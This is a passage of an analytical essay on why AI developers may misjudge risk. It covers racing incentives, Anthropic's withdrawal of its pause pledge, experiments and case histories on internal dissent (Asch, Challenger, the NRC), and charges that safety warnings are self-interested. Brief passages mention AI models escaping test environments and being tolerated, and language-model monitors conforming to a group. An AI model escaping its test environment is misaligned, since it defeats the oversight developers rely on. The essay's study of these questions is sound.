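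Dividing up the work can leave doubts unaddressed. At OpenAI, a tester with doubts can reasonably think that weighing the risk is the Safety Advisory Group's job. The group can assume that the chief executive will consider the wider picture, and the chief executive can point to the group's recommendation. Each of them may have a doubt that seems too small to act on, without anyone considering those doubts together.

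No one has to plan this, because companies have ordinary business reasons to divide work and replace people who leave. The result can be reckless even if all the employees are decent. But resignations still hurt a company, especially when the people who leave have rare skills, and employees can sometimes stop a release without resigning. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company called off its release. The problem is worst when staff can't tell how many colleagues agree with them, or when the people who hear their objections have already promised a launch date.

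### Racing with accurate beliefs

Competition can produce reckless behaviour even if everyone involved judges the danger correctly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. If more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

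Once the market passes a critical size, companies continue to race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In a simplified example, four equal companies are racing. The winner earns 20 unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 20% chance of happening and costs every company 100. Winning is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. A company that quits still faces the same risk from its rivals, so its expected result is −20. A company that stays also has a one in four chance of winning the prize, which adds 0.25 × 0.8 × 20 = 4 and makes its expected result −16. Each company therefore prefers to stay, although all four would be better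 off if they all stopped and got zero.

A worse catastrophe doesn't change the decision. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, staying is worth −196 and quitting is worth −200, so the advantage of staying is still 4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about when competitors choose to deploy a system. The danger affects all of them, so it cancels out of their decisions and doesn't deter them.

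My example assumes that the risk stays the same when one company quits. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, a company can sometimes make everyone safer by committing to slower development, because rivals who believe the commitment slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a company may support regulation for selfish reasons, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to cut safety. Warning about AI while spending billions on building it is therefore not good evidence that an executive is lying or self-deceived.

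### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is a good test of these explanations, because the company gave its reasons in detail. It published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that omitted this commitment.

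Anthropic had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. In its announcement, it said that the thresholds had proved too ambiguous for that, and that governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and growth first. It also doubted that it could meet its own later requirements alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the later requirements loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

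*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become "less safe".

Anthropic replaced the pledge with one list of precautions it would take whatever its rivals did and another of precautions it thought the whole industry should take. It promised to publish non-binding safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances.

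According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, disagrees. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise.

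Karnofsky also gives the best evidence that the old policy put pressure on people's judgement. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He is better placed to know than outsiders, but if Kunda is right, people whose judgement this pressure had distorted would sincerely say the same.

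Anthropic's actions in unclear cases are better evidence than its staff's recollections. Motivated reasoning would be expected to make it treat unclear results as safe, but the company says it applied stricter safeguards when it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed a threshold. This counts in its favour. However, it also says the burden of those safeguards was reasonable, so caution required fairly little sacrifice. The next level might have required a pause, and Anthropic changed the policy before reaching it.

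The argument about rivals is reasonable on its face, but Anthropic's two and a half years of experience with the pledge were a poor test of what a firm pledge could achieve. If rivals won't slow down in response to a pledge, a company that keeps its pledge loses its position and may do little for safety. Although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, this had not led to the agreement on risk that Anthropic wanted. But Anthropic had said publicly that it might withdraw its promise if others didn't follow, so its competitors had little reason to think that it would really stop.

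Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry and may have judged the changes harshly. Still, four companies with different leaders and staff made similar changes, so competition is a more likely cause than anything peculiar to Anthropic. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

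On this evidence, Anthropic's decision looks more like a reasoned response to rivals than the result of a distorted view of the danger. The company did not claim that its models had become safer or that the protections it had once required were unnecessary. Two months later it held back Mythos Preview to its own disadvantage, which would be odd if it had convinced itself there was little to worry about.

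Self-interest and selection are most likely to distort the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. The argument against a unilateral pause depends on this belief, and the company's staff have good reason to want it to be true. Staff at other developers can believe the same about their own employers, and they can't all be right about which company is the most responsible. Anthropic's announcement gives no estimate of how much the company's own progress speeds up its rivals, which anyone would need to know before concluding that a pause would make things worse.

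## The case that internal dissent corrects errors

A company with biased staff can still make good decisions if someone inside it notices an error and says so in time. Employees see problems long before outsiders do, and an executive can act on a warning the same day. Experiments support the idea that disagreement improves decisions, but the histories of NASA and the US nuclear regulator show that an organisation can listen to an objection, or set up a formal procedure for raising objections, and still carry on as before.

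### Five reviewers

Suppose five people each review a model separately, and each has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

P(exactly three right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

P(exactly four right) = 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360

P(all five right) = 0.7⁵ = 0.168

These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785.

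The improvement depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they are right or wrong together, and the group is right 70% of the time, the same as one person. If they share their errors in half of all cases and err separately in the rest, the group is right about 77% of the time. Staff at an AI developer run the same tests, read the same papers and own shares in the same company, so a hundred of them may provide only a few independent opinions.

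Adding reviewers makes the majority's judgement less reliable if each reviewer is wrong more often than right. Five people who each have a 40% chance of being right produce a correct majority only 32% of the time. A company that has mostly hired people who underestimate a danger can't fix the problem by consulting more such people.

AI developers don't decide by majority vote. At OpenAI the chief executive has the final say, so a lone dissenter matters only if they are willing to speak and they change what the chief executive or the advisers believe.

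### One ally

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how hard it is to contradict a group (Asch, 1955, *Opinions and Social Pressure*). He asked groups of seven to nine students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, and people working alone got it wrong less than 1% of the time. But all but one of the students in each group were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real subjects went along with the group in 36.8% of their answers in those rounds, though about a quarter never did.

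Some of those who gave in decided they must be wrong. Others agreed aloud even though they suspected the rest of the group was copying the first speaker. A manager who hears no objections in a meeting therefore can't tell whether anyone has doubts.

Asch found that a single truthful partner cut subjects' errors to a quarter of their previous level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one member of the group chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's choice. A colleague who exaggerates a model's danger could similarly make it easier for others to report what they have seen.

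The effect mostly disappeared in a version where the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. Subjects then gave in about as often as people who had never had a partner. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less. This is weak evidence that a dissenter who resigns may discourage colleagues less than one who publicly backs down, although missing part of an experiment is very different from quitting a job.

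Later researchers have repeated the basic result many times. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) tested 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also describe an earlier study in which payment reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones. That study was small, but it may be relevant here because judging whether an AI model is dangerous is a hard task. The benefit of an ally has held up too. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Conformity* cites a 1969 experiment in which a partner helped even when his answer was wrong, and one from 1971 in which the partner helped even though he wore thick glasses and complained that he couldn't see the lines well.

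AI systems now do much of the checking inside AI developers, and they may not respond to an ally as people do. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often twelve language models conformed to a group. Having one ally barely changed the average rate (13.3% without, 14.1% with), whereas in Asch's 1951 experiment it cut the rate from about 32% to 5.5%. Larger models conformed slightly less with an ally, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. Those five are far smaller than the leading developers' models, so the result may not apply to the systems that monitor AI agents.

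### Facts that only one person knows

Dissent can also bring out information. One engineer may know that a test server had the wrong settings, while another has seen the model behave oddly on a long task. Neither fact is alarming alone, and the engineers may not think either is worth mentioning if everyone in the meeting already agrees.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested this with 135 groups of three students, who had to choose one of four candidates as a pilot for an airline. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad.

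In most groups, each member saw only six attributes per candidate. The researchers showed everyone all the good points of the three weaker candidates but divided the bad points among the members. For the best candidate, they showed everyone all the bad points and divided most of the good ones. Each member therefore saw four good points and two bad ones for each weaker candidate, but three of each for the best candidate. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew.

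| What the members preferred before they talked | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all preferred weaker candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had seen all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed from the start. One group that agreed from the start chose a candidate without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

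The evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong is fairly weak. The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus found no such benefit, with 12% of the groups that disagreed finding the answer, against 24% of those that agreed. The benefit of a dissenter who favours the right answer is much clearer, but the researchers couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random, and someone who picked the best candidate from misleading information may also have been a better judge or debater.

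Even with such a person present, 38% of the groups chose badly, even though the researchers had told them that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others didn't. People in a meeting about a model's release don't get that help.

### Sincere and appointed dissenters

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that an appointed critic was a poor substitute for a sincere one. A company may therefore gain less from assigning someone to disagree, as the Catholic Church did for centuries by appointing a "devil's advocate" to argue against candidates for sainthood, than from hearing staff who actually disagree.

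Charlan Nemeth describes the experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer, and in every group one member, who was working for the researchers, typed arguments from the same script. Some groups believed this person sincerely disagreed with them, while others knew the researchers had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, people who had faced a sincere dissenter proposed more solutions and better ones. Those who had faced a devil's advocate did no better, even when they knew the advocate believed the arguments.

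In an earlier experiment on compensation for an injury, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for their original view. Nemeth suggests that people take a dissenter more seriously when disagreeing requires courage, and that they don't try to persuade someone who is playing a part.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar when they tested 201 employees and managers instead of students. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. But Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's paper cites two reviews of research in which using a devil's advocate improved group decisions, perhaps because it gives a discussion some structure. Nemeth's experiments measured people's thoughts and proposals, not whether a group made the right decision.

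Developers already employ "red teams", who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Unlike a devil's advocate, a red team can produce a working attack, which colleagues have to explain even if they doubt the team's sincerity.

Outside the laboratory, the benefits of disagreement are less reliable. The review *Conflict in intensive care units* reports that meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier results) have found only a weak link between disagreement about the work and a team's overall performance. The benefits are larger when the measure is the quality of a particular decision, when the team is more senior, and when the disagreement doesn't turn personal. A developer's release decision meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet when a colleague's launch depends on the outcome.

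### Leaving or speaking up

Dissenters can also give up and leave. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). When people leave, leaders can see that something is wrong but may not learn what it is, whereas people who speak up can tell them. Loyalty makes people more willing to stay and argue, and leaders take their arguments more seriously if they might otherwise leave.

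Unvested shares give unhappy employees a reason to stay, which should encourage them to speak up. But the shares also make a threat to resign less believable, because everyone knows how much money the employee would lose.

Hirschman saw that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. Suppose six of a developer's 20 safety reviewers would object to a release. If the company picks three of the 20 at random to review it, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them will object. If four of the six objectors resign and the company replaces them with people who aren't worried, the chance falls to 28%. The company's procedure hasn't changed, and its managers may conclude from the quieter meetings that the models are getting safer.

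The remaining objectors may also find that colleagues stop listening. Hirschman described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War came to be treated as the government's in-house devil's advocates, even though their doubts were sincere. The doubters felt they had done their duty, and their colleagues felt they had heard both sides. But because everyone knew in advance what the doubters would say, their objections had little influence.

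A departure can still help if it shocks the people who remain or alerts outsiders. But it is a poor way to correct a particular decision, because the person who understood the problem is no longer there when the company discusses it.

### Challenger and Columbia

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints and let hot gas escape. They wanted to wait until the rings were at least 53°F, their temperature at the coldest previous launch.

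NASA officials on the conference call challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's staff asked for time to talk in private. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers decided without asking the engineers to vote, and Thiokol told NASA that it supported the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

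The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials with the final say hadn't known about the engineers' original advice. It also found that the engineers had never presented their best evidence. They had looked only at the flights with damaged rings, and one of those was in warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. But all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. As in the experiment with the pilots, the group had the facts it needed but didn't put them together.

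The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the error had begun years earlier. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When it did and the shuttle still returned safely, engineers and managers studied the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. Each safe return made the next case of damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". Nobody had to lie or break a rule, and by 1986 the engineers were arguing against a standard they had helped to set. An AI developer whose models keep escaping from test environments without doing lasting harm could come to accept the escapes in the same way.

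NASA made a similar mistake in 2003, when a piece of foam struck the shuttle *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it to the managers. *Columbia* broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The official inquiry found that managers had expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, although the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether it was.

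NASA handled a later disagreement better. In February 2009, engineers disagreed about whether *Discovery* could fly safely, because a fuel valve had broken on an earlier mission. Managers let the argument continue through long meetings, postponed the launch and ordered more tests. *Discovery* flew safely in March. Nobody knows whether a February flight would also have been safe, but this time managers delayed the launch because of engineers' doubts, without requiring proof of danger.

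### A formal right to disagree

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has tried to make dissent depend less on managers' willingness to listen by giving staff two formal ways to object. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*, an employee who disagrees with a document under review can file a "non-concurrence", which obliges the agency to respond in writing. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion. According to an NRC poster, this can concern a technical, legal or policy question.

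A case from 2008 shows how the second route works. Someone objected to the way NRC staff were closing a long-running safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling system. Leeds, the director of the NRC's reactor office, appointed three people on 4 November to examine the objection (Leeds 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum 2017) explains that such a panel reports its findings to a senior manager, who makes the decision. A submitter who is still dissatisfied can appeal. A list of documents that the NRC released (NRC 2010) shows that Leeds sent his views on the appeal to a more senior official in July 2009, eight months after he appointed the panel.

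This process gave the objector a hearing from people whose job was to examine the objection, and the public could eventually read the papers. But it was slow, and the director of the office that oversees reactors chose the people who would judge a complaint about a reactor issue.

The NRC has revised the process several times. A review panel at the NRC (2002) recommended a 120-day limit, a right of appeal, recognition for employees who filed objections and an informal discussion before filing. In July 2023 the NRC (2023) approved a directive that introduced a faster route for resolving cases and allowed deputy directors to decide them.

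Many staff nevertheless think objecting is bad for their careers. Government Executive (2014) describes an NRC survey in which three quarters of the participants said they had received poor performance reviews after raising objections. Some 63% felt colleagues had excluded them from work, and a quarter thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

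People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and someone who loses an argument may wrongly blame that for a bad review. But the agency's inspector general confirmed several of the complaints about reviews. Fear can also silence people who have never suffered retaliation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, only 15% of NRC staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through a Differing Professional Opinion. The group campaigns for tougher nuclear regulation, but it took its figures from surveys of the agency's employees.

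The agency has known about the problem for years. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes Renee Pedersen's 100-page internal study of retaliation. Pedersen had managed both procedures. At a workshop in June 2025, former commissioners and staff were still discussing how to improve the procedures, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). The procedures may still be worthwhile, since a few good objections a year could justify them. But the NRC doesn't sell reactors, and its staff don't own shares in companies that do. If they are afraid to object even so, an AI developer can't assume that a complaints form will be enough for its own employees.

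### What would make an AI developer listen

In an open letter in June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI developers for something similar, an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a more detailed plan for handling dissent within a possible US government project to build AGI. She wants a channel that obliges leaders to resolve an objection, rather than one that merely informs them of it. A panel of three experts from outside the objector's chain of command would examine each case, and the objector could appeal. The objector could also remain anonymous by having a representative argue the case.

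Any such channel works only if dissenters have the relevant facts. Staff who can read the test results and the records of a model's behaviour are far more useful critics than staff who receive only a summary, and a summary is all that ordinary employees may request under OpenAI's framework.

The people making the decision must also hear the objection. At NASA, the officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch never heard the objections to it. Colleagues should hear the objection too, because Asch's experiments suggest that one open dissenter makes it easier for others to speak. This is harder when the objector is anonymous. A representative can present the objection and protect the objector from retaliation, but Nemeth's work suggests that people take an argument less seriously when the speaker seems to be playing a role.

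Someone should then have to answer the dissent in writing and, as Kunda's review suggests, should know this before seeing the evidence. But the reply also needs a critical reader. Thiokol's managers sent NASA a signed page of reasons for launching *Challenger*, but the officials who received it already wanted to launch.

Finally, ignoring the objection must put some burden on the decision-maker. Hastings-Woodhouse would allow any member of the technical staff to halt a training run at once, much as Toyota lets any worker on a production line pull a cord to stop it. Continuing the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Leaders could still overrule the objector, but they would have to decide to restart the run instead of letting it continue. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this power and suggests that staff could instead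 request a halt and get a quick review.

A private developer would find this harder than a government project with no domestic rivals, because every false alarm would give its competitors time to catch up. An easier measure would be to publish serious objections and the developer's replies alongside the system card, with names and dangerous details removed. If an executive dismissed a warning that later proved correct, the dismissal would then be on the public record.

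## The case that warnings are self-interested too

Employees who object to a release have interests of their own, and so do executives who tell the public that AI could kill everyone. If money can lead people to understate a system's dangers, then money, influence or fame can lead others to exaggerate them. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Many who question the warnings are more careful, and accept that AI has risks but think the people who warn about them exaggerate because they benefit from it.

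### How alarm could pay

A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that the product is powerful. Software that can break into a bank's computer systems can probably also do the bank's routine office work. On this view, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview was very effective advertising, because potential customers learned from news reports how capable the model was.

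David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in May 2025 of "trying to grab headlines" with sensational versions of legitimate concerns. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a page hostile to the company, collects his remarks. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, went further in September 2026, putting the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0% (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). An article by Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, takes its title from his opinion of the AI leaders who spread such fears.

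Sceptics can also cite OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was then OpenAI's research director. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that GPT-2 now looks primitive. But the harms OpenAI feared were far less serious than extinction, and a company can honestly overestimate a new model's dangers.

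A more common charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Suppose a law makes every developer spend $20 million a year on audits. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate, but 40% of the sales of a start-up that earns $50 million. If the start-up gives up because of the cost, Anthropic has one fewer competitor.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance asked whether safety rules that a "massive incumbent" requests would benefit the public or the incumbent, as quoted in From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*. In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). When AI executives called for regulation in September 2026, Vance said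 it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* notes that he named no company and didn't explain what any of them hoped to gain.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan to "pace the frontier", under which developers would slow down together, would burden newcomers and might also hurt the makers of open models, which anyone can download. The word "cartel" suggests a further benefit to the developers. Firms in a cartel agree to produce less so that all of them earn more, and developers that slowed down together could each spend less without falling behind the others. The charge also comes from outside the American right. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, the British journalist Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

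Charities and researchers may depend on fear too. In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar. In *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*, the policy analyst Wojick cites a list of 36 groups that have together received almost half a billion dollars from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. "Raising the alarm is part of fundraising," he writes. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had also spent $48 million on that year's US elections by mid-October.

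Selection can skew opinion at these charities, as it can at a developer. If only those above 15% among the 1,000 imaginary engineers with estimates from 0 to 20% wanted to work for a safety charity, its staff's average estimate would be 17.5%. Anyone who later decided that the danger was small would probably leave.

An employee who resigns in protest can also gain attention. The Blaze calls AI alarm "a route to celebrity and political influence" and gives the example of Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic helped set off the public debate of September 2026.

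### Warnings that cost something

The blogger Scott Alexander replies to most of these charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on Astral Codex Ten. Some people who warn about AI have given up money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon forfeited his unvested shares. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, reports that Robert O'Callahan, whose team at Google was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

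The prospect of fame doesn't explain these decisions well, because few people who resign become famous and none can count on it. But their sacrifices are better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. Someone whose friends all expect a catastrophe can give up a fortune over a danger they sincerely overestimate.

Several leaders were also worried before they had AI companies to promote. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei was debating how superintelligence might destroy humanity. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and asked governments to regulate it. These early worries can't have come from a commercial interest the leaders didn't yet have, which is strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the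 danger to raise their share prices. It is weaker evidence about how loudly their leaders would warn today if warnings hurt sales.

Warnings made privately inside a company are poor advertising, because customers don't hear them. In 2017 Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, gave its executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race between AI developers. He suggested a coalition that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. The warning could still have served an interest, since Amodei led a faction that was competing with Brockman's for influence.

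Developers' treatment of their staff is also hard to reconcile with the claim that their warnings are marketing. Current employees seldom discuss extinction in public, mainly because their companies' culture discourages it, and thezvi argues that a company trying to spread fear wouldn't silence its most frightened staff. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that used fear to sell would still want to control what was said and who said it.

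If profit drove the warnings, those who stood to profit should be the most alarmed, so people outside the companies provide a better test. According to Astral Codex Ten, a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, mostly academics, found that over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, and academics also benefit when their subject seems important, though not from rules that protect Anthropic. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation wasn't enough and called for an indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development. Such a moratorium would take away the leading developers' main way of growing.

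### What the rules would cost the companies that want them

Capture is more plausible for some rules than for others. Audits have a fairly fixed price, so they hurt small companies most, while a slowdown costs more for companies with more to sell. If a three-month delay to new models cost Anthropic 5% of one quarter's sales, it would lose about $850 million, over 40 times the audit bill in the earlier example. A long slowdown would also make it harder for Anthropic to pay for its computing commitments. A start-up far behind the frontier might lose nothing and get time to catch up.

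Sacks's own complaint supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 he called a proposed body that would test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. The companies with the most new models to release would spend the most time waiting for approval.

Asking for a rule is much easier than obeying one, however, and a company risks little by requesting regulation that the president opposes. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September 2026 that none of the companies backing Amodei's plan had named a model it would delay as a result. OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, but it did so because of the model's behaviour rather than as part of a joint slowdown.

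The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that Amodei may want the industry to write its own standards so that governments don't impose tougher ones, which is almost the opposite of Vance's accusation. Both accusations could be true if the companies wrote rules that were hard on newcomers and easy on themselves. But if a critic would see self-interest whether Amodei asked for strict rules, asked for weak rules or refused to discuss rules, his choice among them gives that critic no evidence about his motives.

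The industry's political spending doesn't fit a simple story of regulatory capture either. Brockman, OpenAI's president, planned to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, an election fund backed by technology executives and investors who favour faster AI development. That donation would be strange if OpenAI's leaders wanted heavy regulation to shut out rivals. Curi reports that Brockman withdrew it partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

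### The accusers' own interests

People who accuse others of self-interest usually have interests too. Nvidia is worth $5.3 trillion because developers buy its chips, and a slowdown could reduce demand for them. When CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him, he answered that Nvidia's success depended on the safe deployment of its products. Amodei or Altman could say the same about their own companies. Sacks comes from venture capital, which invests in start-ups. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two researchers now campaigning about AI's dangers, isn't worried about them and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

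Anthropic's defenders have interests at stake too. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's 2025 article *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune (2025) quotes the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns a stake in Anthropic, calling the company "one of the good guys".

The venture capitalist Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, applies the reasoning to companies on both sides of the debate over open and closed models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft favour closed models because they have invested in them and sell the computing power that runs them. Meta favoured open models because it earned its money from products such as Instagram, which better AI would improve.

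Even safety charities have mixed interests. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Charities that hope to receive some of this money benefit when developers prosper, so a warning that drove down the developers' share prices could also reduce the charities' funding.

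Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false. If it did, Anthropic's warnings, Huang's reassurances and Sacks's accusations would all be false, which is impossible because some of them contradict each other.

### What a motive proves

A motive doesn't show that a claim is wrong, but it can change how much the claim should move a listener. Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability after new evidence, shows by how much:

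P(unsafe | statement) = P(unsafe) × P(statement | unsafe) ÷ [P(unsafe) × P(statement | unsafe) + P(safe) × P(statement | safe)]

Suppose 20 out of every 100 new AI systems are unsafe. A disinterested judge approves as safe 95% of the safe systems (76 of 80) and 10% of the unsafe ones (two of 20). Two of the 78 approved systems are therefore unsafe, so the judge's approval lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to about 3%.

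A judge with a conflict of interest also approves 95% of the 80 safe systems, but approves 60% of the 20 unsafe ones, or 12. Of the 88 approved systems, 12 are unsafe, so approval lowers the chance that a system is unsafe only from 20% to about 14%.

Incentives affect warnings in the same way. Suppose a critic with nothing to gain warns about 5% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, while a critic who benefits from alarm warns about 50% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. A warning from the first critic is stronger evidence of danger, because that critic is eight times as likely to warn about an unsafe system as a safe one, and the second is less than twice as likely.

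| Statement | How often, if the system is safe | How often, if it is unsafe | Chance that it is unsafe, given the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested judge says "safe" | 95% | 10% | 3% |
| Conflicted judge says "safe" | 95% | 60% | 14% |
| Disinterested critic warns | 5% | 40% | 67% |
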